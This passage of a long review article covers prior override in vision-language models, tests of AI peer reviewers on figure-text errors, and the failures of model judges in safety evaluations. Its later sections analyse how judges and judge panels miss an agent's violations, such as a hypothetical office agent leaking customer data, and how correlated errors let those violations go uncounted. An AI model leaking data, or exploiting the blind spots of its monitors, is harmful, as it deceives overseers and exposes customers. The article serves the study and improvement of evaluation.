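The experiment doesn't test whether switching off these heads would cure prior override. When the question is what colour a strawberry usually is, "red" is the right answer, and a model that says "blue" has let the image override its knowledge. The researchers also kept only items on which the model answered both questions correctly, so their sample contains no prior overrides. The heads are a plausible cause of prior override because they can favour a remembered answer over a conflicting image. Testing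 this would require switching them off in a case where the model has called a blue banana yellow.

### Why the steering results differ

If a model's hidden states contain the right answer, shifting them in the right direction might make the model give that answer. Reported success ranges from almost complete to very small, partly because the studies have different starting points.

| Study | What the researchers changed | Starting point | Result |
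|---|---|---|---|
| Golovanevsky and colleagues | Added the difference between asking about "this" and "most" objects | 0%, on items the model first got wrong | 99.3% of colour and 80.8% of size answers moved to the image's answer |
| Nooralahzadeh and colleagues | Added the difference between altered and ordinary images | 83.6 to 88.4% correct, on all held-out colour items | Gains of up to 3.8 points |
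| Vankadaru and DuTell | Tripled the signal from 20 heads | 0%, on items the prior had won | 12 to 33% recovered |
| Li and colleagues | Set one learned direction towards the image or the prior | 14.7% of items right under both instructions | 37.7% |

InternVL2 already scored 83.6% on the 293 colour items that Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used, so it could gain at most 16.4 points, which makes its 3.8-point gain from steering larger than it sounds. Steering corrected 14 of its about 48 wrong answers and made 3 right answers wrong, a net gain of 11. For each of the three models they steered, the best setting corrected roughly 15 to 32% of the wrong answers, close to the 12 to 33% that Vankadaru and DuTell recovered.

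The 99.3% counts only the answers that moved in the desired direction, and not any correct answers that the same push would make wrong. The researchers also calculated the push from pictures in Visual CounterFact itself. Most importantly, the push is the difference between two questions, so adding it to a model that is answering about most strawberries may just make the model answer about the one in the picture. The result shows precise control over which source the model uses, but it doesn't show that the push corrects misreadings, because a model that says most strawberries are red hasn't misread the picture.

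Steering was less effective at moving answers from the image to the prior. In the earlier version of the paper, it moved only 46 to 57% of colour answers in this direction, compared with 90 to 94% from the prior to the image. This fits Lietzow and colleagues' finding that models follow the image by default on such pictures.

Li and colleagues set a stricter test. For the same item, the model must follow the image when steered one way and its knowledge when steered the other. They found the steering direction in models they had trained on the task, then applied it to the versions without that training. A random direction lowered the score to 5.9%, so the gain did not come from arbitrary disturbance of the model.

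None of these interventions is a general fix yet. Vankadaru and DuTell used WHOOPS to choose which attention heads to amplify. On a second benchmark, ViLP, amplifying those heads beat amplifying random ones in only five of nine models and made too many correct answers wrong. The two other corrections they tried, in three LLaVA models, did not raise overall accuracy on natural photographs. *Beyond Perception Errors* reports that steering in late layers recovered some of the accuracy lost under reversed rules, but the gains were small on Connect Four and depended on first choosing a suitable example to copy from.

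### From colours to plots

The strongest internal evidence concerns single words, mostly colours, in open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. The main exceptions are the larger models that Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tested. One of these, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL, still named the usual colour of some altered objects. None of these studies measured a model while it described the trend in a plot. A trend is harder to trace than a colour because it depends on many points at once, and the answer may run to several sentences. The arrow diagrams are the closest to a scientific figure, and for these the visual encoder itself gave only weak signals about how the shapes were connected.

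Of the 19 tests of their account that Vankadaru and DuTell specified in advance, two succeeded in every model, seven failed, seven gave mixed results and three could not be completed. One failure has practical consequences: they expected that sharpening the contradicting object or increasing its contrast would raise the image's win rate, but it did not in any of the nine models they tried. Cropping a clear picture to the object lowered the win rate in eight of the nine. But when they blurred the whole picture and restored only the object, the win rate rose by 10 to 35 points in all nine.

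More detail therefore helps mainly when the model doesn't already have it, which may well be the case for subtle faults in plots. Li and colleagues chose large, obvious features because visual encoders tend to discard small objects and fine texture, and their redrawn animals kept the right number of legs but lost fine detail. A few suspicious points among hundreds, as in bluffbench2, are much more like fine detail than like a fifth leg, so evidence that a model encodes a blue banana doesn't show whether it encodes those points.

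For open models, a probe could show whether a model that misses a subtle fault in a plot failed to encode it or encoded it without reporting it. Researchers would train the probe to tell plots with a subtle fault from matched plots without one, using only the model's hidden states. If the probe failed at every layer, the likely cause would be a resolution failure, and researchers could try a larger or clearer plot. If it succeeded while the model still reported nothing unusual, the hidden states would contain the detail, and the error would lie in how the model later used it or selected what to report.

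## Tests of AI reviewers on figures and errors in papers

Experiments with altered images usually give a model one picture and one question about it. A model reviewing a paper has to decide for itself what to check. The paper may contain a dozen figures, and no one tells the model which of them conflicts with the text.

### AI reviews at conference scale

The largest trial so far took place at AAAI-26, the 2026 meeting of a major AI conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on GPT-5 that reviewed all 22,977 papers in the full review process in less than a day, at a cost of under a dollar per paper. Each paper received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI reviews did not include scores or replace any human reviewers.

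The system could see figures because it received each paper as a PDF, which GPT-5 processes as both extracted text and page images. Biswas and colleagues also supplied a separate text version because the model misread equations and tables when it had only the PDF. Five stages then assessed the paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. The instructions for the correctness stage included verifying figures.

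Authors and committee members returned 2,009 questionnaires about AI reviews and 3,825 about human ones. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than the human ones for identifying technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews made somewhat more technical errors of their own, and 49.4% of committee members agreed that the AI review had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. These are the opinions of people who chose to respond, and no question was specifically about figures.

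Other systems are already in use. *Beyond Final Decisions* (2026) cites an AI-assisted reviewing experiment at NeurIPS 2026, another large AI conference. Before submitting a paper, authors can also check it with paid services such as Reviewer3 and Refine.ink or with the public Stanford Agentic Reviewer. The Stanford system is closed-source and its workings are undocumented, so users can't tell how it handles figures.

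### Errors that the text can reveal

A reviewer's recall is the share of real errors it reports, which is 100% minus its miss rate. Its precision is the share of the errors it reports that are real.

Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, tested whether AI models could find the errors in SPOT, a set of 83 papers containing 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the known errors (recall), and only 6.1% of the errors it reported matched a known one (precision). Some of the others could have been real errors that no one had recorded, but experts who examined two of the papers found only one such case.

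o3 did far better on some kinds of error than on others. Given four attempts, it found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated or manipulated images. GPT-4.1 found 44.4% of the image errors, although it found almost none of the mathematical ones.

A reader could find 48 of the 91 errors without any figures. On these, o3's recall was 34.6% with the figures and 25.7% without them, but most of the other models did slightly better without the figures, which seem to have distracted them.

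Newer models find many more errors in text. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors were mathematical, numerical, citation-related or general, such as an abstract that contradicts the rest of the paper.

| Reviewer | Astrophysics errors found | Machine-learning errors found |
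|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 40.7% | Not tested |

Skepthical, the researchers' own system, combines several models, checks mathematics with computer algebra and numbers with code, and retrieves cited papers. Most of the 12 systems in the study had false-positive rates below 10% on clean copies of the papers.

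Biswas and colleagues ran a similar test with 783 errors planted in papers from the previous year's conference. A single prompt found 43% of them, and the full AAAI-26 system found 64%. They don't report precision, and some of the planted errors were trivial. Two people inspected a sample of 35 and agreed that only 22 were errors a review should mention.

In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), a multi-step reviewer beat a single prompt by 10 to 18 points on errors in claims, reasoning and experiments, but by only 1.5 points on errors in mathematical symbols.

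A newer model is not always a better reviewer. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 caught 59 of 100 planted errors and the later Opus 4.8, with extended thinking turned on, caught 52, although the difference could be due to chance.

High scores on these tests are weak evidence that an AI reviewer can read figures, because a reviewer could score well without looking at any. Zubeldia et al. and Biswas et al. both planted errors by editing a paper's LaTeX source, the text file that produces the finished document. Such edits change words, equations and tables but normally do not change image files. Some of the altered sentences may contradict a figure, but neither study reports those cases separately.

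### Errors that only the figure reveals

*PRISMM-Bench* (Selch, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tests models on real conflicts between text and figures. It uses 384 inconsistencies that human reviewers had pointed out in papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and turns them into four-option multiple-choice questions. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort had the highest average score of 21 models, 53.9%, where guessing would score 25%.

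Accuracy fell as models received more of the paper. When asked what the inconsistency was, GPT-5 was right 63.8% of the time if it saw only the conflicting parts, 58.1% if it saw the whole page and 46.9% if it saw the whole paper. Models received the whole paper as five collages of page images, so low image resolution may explain some of the drop.

The wording of the options also gave away some answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose correctly 57.6% of the time without seeing any of the paper. Selch and colleagues rewrote the options in a uniform format for their main tests, which cut that score to 34.0%.

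Every PRISMM-Bench question states that an inconsistency exists. In *When Figures Disagree with Text*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) removed that hint by giving six models 31 complete papers from the same collection and asking only for a review. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all older than the leading models of late 2026. In one paper, a caption described a setup as taking text input, but the diagram showed a photograph going into it.

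Of 1,445 reviews, 60.6% mentioned the flawed figure or table, but only 47 (3.3%) identified what was wrong with it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 37 of those 47. The 3.3% is probably too high, because AI models graded the reviews. When two of the researchers checked 19 of the accepted diagnoses, both confirmed only ten.

The models mentioned flawed figures and tables about as often as sound ones nearby (57.9% versus 53.6%, a difference that could be due to chance). A comment on a figure is therefore poor evidence that the reviewer compared it with the text.

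In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues changed what the models received. They also separated the papers whose error was visible only in the figure from those where the text contained the evidence too. The table shows how often a review identified the error:

| What the model received | Error visible only in the figure (20 papers) | Evidence also in the text (11 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Text without figures | 0% | 6.1% |
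| The whole paper | 1.7% | 9.1% |
| The whole paper and the name of the flawed figure | 15.8% | 28.8% |

Across all 31 papers, naming the flawed figure in the prompt raised the success rate from 4.3% to 20.4%, even though the prompt did not say anything was wrong with it. Telling the models to look for contradictions without naming a figure produced a success rate of 7.0%, which is not clearly different from 4.3%. Zhang and colleagues also had the models rank the figures by importance to the paper to choose which ones to check. The flawed figure was in the top three in only 34% of runs, and the success rate was 4.8%.

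Many of the misses seem to occur because the model never compares the figure with the text. It then has no conflict to resolve, so these misses are closer to omissions than to prior override. But the models still missed about four in five errors when the relevant figure was identified. The study can't show how many of those misses came from override, poor resolution or a failure to connect the right part of the figure with the right sentence. On 14 papers, the researchers supplied both the relevant part of the figure and the sentence it contradicted, and the success rate was still only 15.5%.

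Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 papers by rewriting the text and leaving the figures unchanged. Two older open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral Large, found 12.1% of the errors with an ordinary prompt and 22.2% when told to cross-check numbers, claims and figures. With the ordinary prompt, neither model caught any of the sentences that reversed the direction of a trend. Only nine errors were certified as visible solely in a figure, and the models did not reliably detect any error by checking it against its figure.

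Supplying the figures lowered the detection rate and raised the models' scores for the papers. Qwen's scores rose by 0.5 to 0.9 points out of 10. Half of the reviews written without access to the figures described them despite instructions to write "not assessable". *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) found such comments rare in its own text-only reviews, but one review criticized a figure the model had never received for lacking clear axis labels.

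### Charts designed to mislead

A chart can mislead a model that has no expectation about its subject. Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Chart Deception*, made 800 pairs of charts. The charts in each pair showed the same data, but one had a misleading design, such as an upside-down vertical axis or bars that did not start at zero. Ten models answered the same neutral question about each chart, giving over 16,000 responses.

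Upside-down axes significantly changed the answers of all ten models. Stretched or flattened charts affected nine models, bars that did not start at zero affected seven, and three-dimensional pie charts affected three. These are counts of models with a detectable effect, and they do not measure how many charts each model misread. The study ran 80 such tests, of which about four would appear significant by chance if no design had any effect.

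This fault differs from prior override because the image itself leads to the wrong answer. When an axis is upside down, the model describes the line's slope as it appears on the page and ignores the axis labels. Reading "higher" as "more" is also a kind of expectation, but it is about how charts work, and neutral labels would not remove it.

A reviewer can have both faults at once. Suppose sales fell, but a paper reports that they rose and plots them on an upside-down axis. The line appears to rise, so both the text and the chart's appearance support the false claim. If sales had risen, the same axis would make the line appear to fall, and a reviewer that expects a rise may be less likely to be misled by the design.

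Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2026) extended the study in *Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models*. They introduced a score for errors caused by the misleading design, which excludes errors a model also makes on the honest chart. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 0.099 to 0.024 when the system extracted a structured description of the chart before answering.

Seto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs have Visualization Literacy* that Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash beat earlier human results on a modified chart-reading test. But all three did poorly at identifying misleading charts when the prompt gave no hint of what to look for.

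*Do Large Language Models Understand Data Visualization Principles?* (Sinnona, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in older models, which were better at fixing design faults in a chart's code than at detecting them. Gemini 2.5 Flash fixed 94.3% of the faults. When given both the code and the image, it scored 0.716 out of 1 for detection on a measure that combines precision and recall.

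### A rising claim and a flat figure

Suppose a paper's abstract states that a drug's effect rises with the dose, as most researchers would expect, but the main figure shows a flat line. An AI reviewer reads the abstract first.

The prior then has two sources. Training leads the model to expect larger doses to have larger effects, and the abstract states that the larger dose did in this case. Anything the model has already written about the paper can strengthen this expectation. In the AAAI-26 system, every stage received the results of the earlier ones, so the correctness stage had a written analysis of the paper's main claims in its input when it examined the figures. Biswas and colleagues did not test whether that analysis affected how the figures were read.

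Results from Selch and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how strong the prior should be. Human reviewers flagged inconsistencies in 17.0% of the papers submitted to ICLR 2025, and about 22% of the cases in PRISMM-Bench were mismatches between a figure and the text. Multiplying these percentages suggests reviewers found such a mismatch in about 4% of papers. If the figure agrees with the abstract in the other 96%, the prior odds of agreement are 24 to 1.

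If the model reads trends correctly 90% of the time, as in the earlier example of Bayes' rule, a line it reads as flat is still 73% likely to be rising (odds of 24 to 9). A model that gives the most likely answer will therefore report a rise. The 4% is only a guide, because reviewers miss some mismatches and many of those they find concern small details.

The review would probably sound confident whether the model was 73% or 99% sure, since in either case it could say that the figure confirms the effect, and the editor would see only that sentence. A detailed explanation would not necessarily help. Blasilli and Angelini (2026), in *True (VIS) Lies*, asked 16 models about charts in 2,336 tweets, half of them misleading. The models gave similar explanations of why a chart was misleading whether or not it actually was.

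The effect of the prior depends on whether the claim is conventional:

| What the text claims | What the figure shows | What the field expects | Likely effect on the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rise | No change | A rise | The reviewer misses the contradiction |
| No change | No change | A rise | The reviewer may dispute a correct result |
| No change | A rise | A rise | The field's expectation helps the reviewer catch the error |

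A false but conventional paper benefits most from prior-dominated perception, because its text and the field's expectations both favour the wrong reading of the figure. The text of a surprising but correct paper supports the figure, so the reviewer has a better chance of reading it properly. The main risk for that paper is a mistaken objection. AI reviewers sometimes make unfounded objections, though not necessarily because of prior expectations. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), an expert describes an AI review that misquoted the authors and then called their claims incorrect.

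When an AI reviewer wrongly objects to a surprising paper, the researchers who wrote it can respond. No one has a similar reason to challenge a mistaken approval, so mistaken approvals are more likely to survive review.

Some of Alharbi's examples are like the last row of the table. In one, an altered sentence says that a model's loss (a measure of its error) rises after the tenth round of training, but the figure shows the usual steady fall. A reviewer guided by the field's expectations should have found that sentence odd. The models' failure to use figures to catch such errors suggests that they relied on the text over the figures or never compared the two.

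### How well the inference holds up

Relying on the text is usually sensible, because authors mostly describe their figures correctly. In the false-caption tests, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still usually described what the figure showed, and the best models now detect most reversed trends in simple plots. A leading model that examined the flat line might well report it. The evidence from Zhang and colleagues suggests that a bigger obstacle is getting the model to compare the figure with the text at all.

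A model that does make the comparison may still tend to agree with the claim. *MuSciClaims* (2025) contains 505 claims that a figure supports and 505 altered versions that it contradicts, and Zhang and colleagues note that models tend to judge such claims as supported. In *SciClaimEval* (2026), models were worse at verifying claims against figures than against tables. Neither result shows whether the claim changed how the model read the figure. A general tendency to answer "supported" would also explain the first result.

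Many errors need no figure, including more than half of those in SPOT. A reviewer that misread every plot could still catch them.

Reviewers could also work from the data behind a figure. In the tests by Zubeldia and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 found 79.1% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers with detailed instructions alone, and 91.1% when it could also run code. A reviewer with the dose data could calculate the slope without reading the line. It would still have to decide to do so, and the calculation would not show whether the figure misrepresents the data.

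No study seems to have measured the central link in this argument by varying what an AI reviewer expects while keeping the figure fixed. Alharbi came closest, changing the text while keeping the figures the same, but did not compare plausible false claims with implausible ones. Blasilli and Angelini varied the information models had about the same chart, but the task was to analyse tweets, and they tested detection only when the models had no warning. *THEMIS* (2026) includes cases in which the text and figure show different trends, but it prompts the model to look for inconsistencies.

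A direct test would put the same figure, showing a flat line, in several versions of one paper. One abstract would claim the expected rise, another would correctly report no change, and a third would make no claim about the trend. Other versions would replace the drug and its effect with neutral names, or show the model the figure before the text. If the model described the line as rising more often when the abstract claimed a rise, the difference would be due to expectation.

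## Tests of model judges and what they imply for safety evaluations

When an AI reviewer wrongly approves a paper, other scientists may still find the error after publication. But in a safety evaluation, evaluators can run thousands of tests to learn how often a model breaks a rule, and a model judge may be the only reader of most of the records.

### From a scenario to a reported rate

Suppose evaluators want to know how often an office agent leaks customer data. They write a scenario in which the agent handles a company's email under instructions never to send customer records outside the company, and they run it 10,000 times with small variations. Each run leaves a transcript of what the agent read, wrote and did. The judge receives the transcript together with grading instructions that define a violation, and answers "violation" or "no violation". The evaluators then divide the number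 of flagged runs by the total and report the result as the agent's violation rate. That figure depends on the judge as well as the agent:

reported rate = true rate × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early paper on the method, describes three ways to use a judge: comparing two answers, scoring one answer, and grading an answer against a reference solution. In the office example, the judge scores one answer, and the definition of a violation partly serves as a reference.

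Most judges read only text, but an agent that operates a computer through its screen also leaves screenshots. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) describes judges that receive the agent's task, its actions as text, and each screen as either an image or a text outline of the page. In the benchmarks it covers, scripts with direct access to the environment supply the correct verdicts. A script could search the office agent's outbox, and expectations about what should be there wouldn't affect the search. But scripts that detect misleading summaries are hard to write, so evaluators still need judges. Developers also use verdicts to pick successful runs for further training, so a missed violation could end up in the training data and teach the next model to repeat it.

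### Which findings about images carry over

A judge that reads text cannot suffer a resolution failure, and the bias rates for five-legged animals cannot be used to estimate its miss rate. But a familiar answer may still outweigh evidence the model already has. In the reversed board games, most of the gap remained when the boards were written out as text, and in the bluffbench trials the main copy of the model rejected a correct written description of the plot. Still, Li and colleagues found that models accepted a surprising fact more readily from a sentence than from a picture, so text judges may be less prone to prior override than image judges. Text judges could also leave things out. A judge told to look for leaked data might not mention that the agent also deleted a log, though Shin's experiments on such omissions used only images.

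### Judges that reject the answer key

An answer key that contradicts what the judge learned in training is the closest thing in text to a counterfactual image. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) made such keys for questions from four data sets and told 13 judges to grade by them. One question asks for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and the key replaces Shere Khan with the actor Bing Russell. A judge marked the candidate answer "Bing Russell" incorrect even though it matched the key.

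On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% with the original keys to 49.8% with randomly swapped ones. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The averages hide two opposite errors, which the results for swapped keys on SciQ show separately:

| Judge | Accepted answers that matched the key | Rejected true answers that contradicted the key |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 85.5% |
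| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.3% | 42.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 47.1% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning version | 92.7% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 91.8% |

When GPT-4o made errors, it mostly failed answers that it should have passed. The small Qwen3 model did the reverse, passing 76% of the answers that the key ruled out, and GPT-5's few errors were mostly of this kind too. In a safety evaluation, a judge making this second kind of error would miss violations of the grading instructions, passing a forbidden action because it looks acceptable by the standards the judge learned in training.

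The judges could follow the procedure when the key did not conflict with their own answers. When the altered key happened to match a judge's own mistaken answer, the judge was nearly as accurate as with the original key. Reasoning before the verdict did not reliably help. On SciQ, it increased GPT-4o's accuracy loss from 48.7 to 66.2 points with random swaps, but reduced the loss from 22.0 to 17.8 points when the swapped answer was plausible.

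These keys are deliberately absurd, and an evaluator would want the judge to report that a key looks wrong. But the evaluator can't tell from a verdict of "incorrect" alone whether the judge applied the key or replaced it with its own answer.

Judges defer to the key much more when they have no firm answer of their own. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, had experts grade 1,200 answers to 200 questions, most of them difficult ones about business and finance. They then measured how well five judges agreed with the experts, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. These are GPT-4o's results when it had to pick the correct one of two answers:

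| Reference that GPT-4o received | Questions it could answer itself | Questions it could not |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| An expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

When the reference contained a subtle mistake, the judges tended to mark correct answers wrong. Krumdick and colleagues saw judges overrule a faulty reference, but only in some cases. The two studies suggest that judges override instructions mainly on simple, well-known facts, and that on hard questions the larger danger is that a judge has no sound basis for its verdict. This could happen when an evaluator tests whether a model gives usable instructions for a dangerous procedure, because a judge that does not know the procedure cannot tell a working answer from a broken one without an expert's reference.

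### Labels that move a score

A name on a document can create an expectation before the judge reads it. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this with material that had no writing style to recognise, in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, and the same models then rated the sets from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence.

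When the judges did not know a set's source, they showed no general preference for their own sets, once the analysis accounted for set quality and excluded two judges that gave most of their ratings on just two adjacent scores. Labelling a set "your own selection" rather than "another language model" raised its scores by 0.29 to 0.57 points, and all ten judges moved in this direction. The set's true source made almost no difference, as sets with the "own" label averaged 4.92 when the label was true and 4.91 when it was false.

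Ratings of story ideas have no right answer, so a label can easily influence them. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) found a smaller effect on ratings of how reliable an answer was, about 0.1 points out of 7 in favour of answers that the prompt attributed to the model itself. When the task was to correct wrong answers, all of those in the comparison were corrected, regardless of the stated author. The errors may have been too easy for any bias to show, but the result suggests that labels matter less where the evidence is clear.

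A small average effect can also hide larger effects on individual documents. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to rate the writing in four of his own documents from 0 to 10. Only the filename above the text changed, for example from "Document_from_Claude" to "Document_from_Chen". Over nearly 11,000 ratings, most average effects were 0.2 points or less. But Sonnet rated an exam answer 0.75 points higher under the Claude label than under rival models' labels, and a book extract 0.56 points lower. Gemini's average gap between "Chen" and "Sergey" was 0.05 points, but it rated one document 0.24 points higher under "Chen" and another 0.35 points lower, with smaller gaps on the rest. An evaluator who checks a judge for label bias by averaging over many transcripts could therefore find almost none even when individual verdicts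 depend on the label.

Labels can also sway a judge that compares two texts directly. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) gave five open models two summaries from the same language model but labelled one as the work of an older kind of system. Compared with blind judging, the labels shifted 29 to 51% of the probability towards the verdict they favoured.

Evaluators can prevent most of this by removing the tested model's name from the transcript, but they cannot stop the judge from forming expectations from the transcript itself, for example from fifty steps of ordinary, helpful work before the violation. None of these studies tested the effect of such expectations, or of a label about past conduct such as "this model has passed every previous audit".

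### Judges that look at images

A model that judges screenshots has to perceive the evidence as well as weigh it. In *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) tested nine VLM judges on charts and other images, each image paired with a written chain of reasoning about it. They made a second version of the reasoning with one false claim about the image and checked whether the judge scored the accurate version higher. A judge that ignored the image would score the accurate version higher at most half the time.

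They also edited the image so that the false claim became true, and measured how often the judge's verdict on that claim changed. Their score is this rate minus the rate at which the verdict changed when they only re-encoded the image, which should have had no effect. The score is about 0 for a judge that ignores the image and 1 for one that always follows it.

| Judge | Scored the accurate reasoning higher | Followed the edited image |
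|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 48% | −0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50% | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o | 65% | 0.43 |
| VisualPRM, trained as a judge | 85% | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87% | 0.70 |

These are averages over four data sets, two of which had only 16 and 22 items. The first column counts ties against the judge, so a score near 50% does not prove that a judge ignored the image. Gemini 3.5 Flash is the only recent general model of the nine, and its lead suggests that the older results understate what current judges can do.

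A judge can use images and still get a low score in the last column, as Khanbayov and Kurban show. On one of the small data sets, Llama 3.2 Vision scored the accurate reasoning higher every time, so it must have used the original images, yet its score for following edits was zero. Either the edits were too faint for it to detect (a resolution failure), or it detected them and a prior outweighed them (prior override). The score does not distinguish between the two. The first test is also closer to real use, because a working judge sees unedited images.

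Fluent writing can make a false description harder to catch. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives examples in which small open judges awarded high scores to well-argued answers that miscounted objects or named the wrong colour. An agent that confidently describes a screen it has misread could also receive a high score.

### Two blind readers and 1,799 pictures of clocks

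AI readers do much better when the question is narrow and nothing in the prompt suggests the answer. Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, studied image generators' tendency to set clocks to ten past ten, as watch advertisements do. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) found that 10:10 was the most common time for each of four generators, appearing in 26 to 48% of their images. Cazzaniga asked generators for pictures of three clocks, usually set to 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20, and needed to know what the 1,799 resulting images showed.

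Two AI readers, GPT-6.1 Sol and a Claude model, separately examined every image. They received copies in shuffled batches, without metadata and labelled with random six-character codes. Neither was told which generator had made an image, which times the prompt had requested or what the study was for. They reported where each hand pointed, and a script sorted the positions into categories such as "correct", "10:10" or "hands swapped". The two readers' categories matched for 96.0% of the dials in the main study and 97.3% in a replication on a second platform. A third model settled most of the disagreements, and Cazzaniga decided the last 20 of 5,385 dials himself.

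The blinding protected against the most obvious source of bias. A reader who knew the prompt asked for 6:50 might have read an unclear dial as 6:50, and one who knew a generator was weak might have expected 10:10. Asking for hand positions instead of the time may also have helped, since a familiar time is easier to supply from memory than two separate angles.

When generators received a drawing of the correct hand positions, the readings matched the requested times on 83% of the dials. Readers who simply expected 10:10 could not have produced that result, so it makes the readings more credible than agreement alone would. The blinding was imperfect, because the same three times recurred across the images in a batch and a reader could have learned them.

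Agreement cannot reveal errors that both readers make. Both models have presumably seen many photographs of clocks at 10:10, and coding the filenames does not remove that prior. If both read a distorted dial as 10:10, the study records a match. Two readers can also agree on the category "other error" while reporting different hand positions. Cazzaniga acknowledges that agreement is not accuracy and that nobody has yet checked a random sample of the agreed dials by eye. Such a check would take little work. If a person examined 300 agreed dials and found no mistakes, the error rate would very probably be below about 1%.

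### Why judges share errors

Models often make the same errors on text tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, but accurate models made similar errors even when their developers and designs differed.

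A judge that holds the same mistaken belief as the model it grades will mark the mistake as correct. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), for example, a large Qwen model grading without an answer key judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate by 10 points. All nine judges in the study favoured models whose errors resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. The researchers also found that errors grow more alike as models become more capable, so more capable judges may not be more independent.

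For a yes-or-no verdict, the important measure is how often judges fail on the same case. The 60% figure does not measure this, because it describes which wrong answer two models choose once both have failed. *Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels* (2026) reports a more useful result from a 2026 study by Kohli, in which a panel of nine text judges carried about as much independent information as two independent judges would. Under the standard formula for correlated measurements, n judges with an average correlation ρ between their errors are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so nine judges are worth two when ρ is about 0.44.

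### What a panel would miss

A hypothetical calculation shows how such sharing could affect the office agent's reported rate. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 runs (2%) contain a violation of a kind the judge does not expect, and one judge misses 60% of them.

Suppose three judges each miss a violation with probability 0.6, and any one of them can flag the run. If they act independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%. If they instead share a single outcome with probability 0.7 and otherwise act independently, the chance rises to 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.216, or 48.5%. In this model the sharing probability is also the correlation between any two judges' misses, so the table includes a row for 0.44.

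| Judges | Violations missed | Violations flagged | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 60% | 80 | 0.8% |
| Three, independent | 21.6% | 157 | 1.6% |
| Three, sharing probability 0.44 | 38.5% | 123 | 1.2% |
| Three, sharing probability 0.7 | 48.5% | 103 | 1.0% |

If the judges share many of their misses, adding two judges raises the reported rate only from 0.8% to 1.0%, which is half the true rate. A majority vote of three independent judges would miss 64.8% of violations, more than a single judge would, because each judge misses more than half of them.

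The calculation assumes that all violations are equally hard to notice and that the judges are equally good and raise no false alarms. The 60% and 0.7 figures are illustrative. No study seems to have measured how often judges miss violations they do not expect, and the rate for a leading model of late 2026 could be much lower. Kohli's finding supports substantial sharing but comes from other tasks.

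Unexpected violations can make comparisons between models misleading, because the panel misses a larger share of them than of familiar ones. Suppose the first agent has a true rate of 2% and a reported rate of 1.0%, while a second agent breaks the rule in 1.5% of runs, in a familiar way that the panel misses only 10% of the time. The second agent's reported rate is 1.35%, so it looks worse than the first even though it breaks the rule less often. Underreporting would do little harm if the panel missed the same share of every model's violations, since evaluators could still compare the models.

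### Calibration on human labels

Evaluators can measure a judge's errors and correct for them, which is the best reply to this argument. They have people label a sample of transcripts, estimate the judge's miss rate and false-alarm rate, and rearrange the earlier formula:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate)

Correcting a reported rate of 1.03% for a miss rate of 48.5% and no false alarms gives the true rate of 2%. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each pair of judge and tested model separately, because the shared errors differ between pairs.

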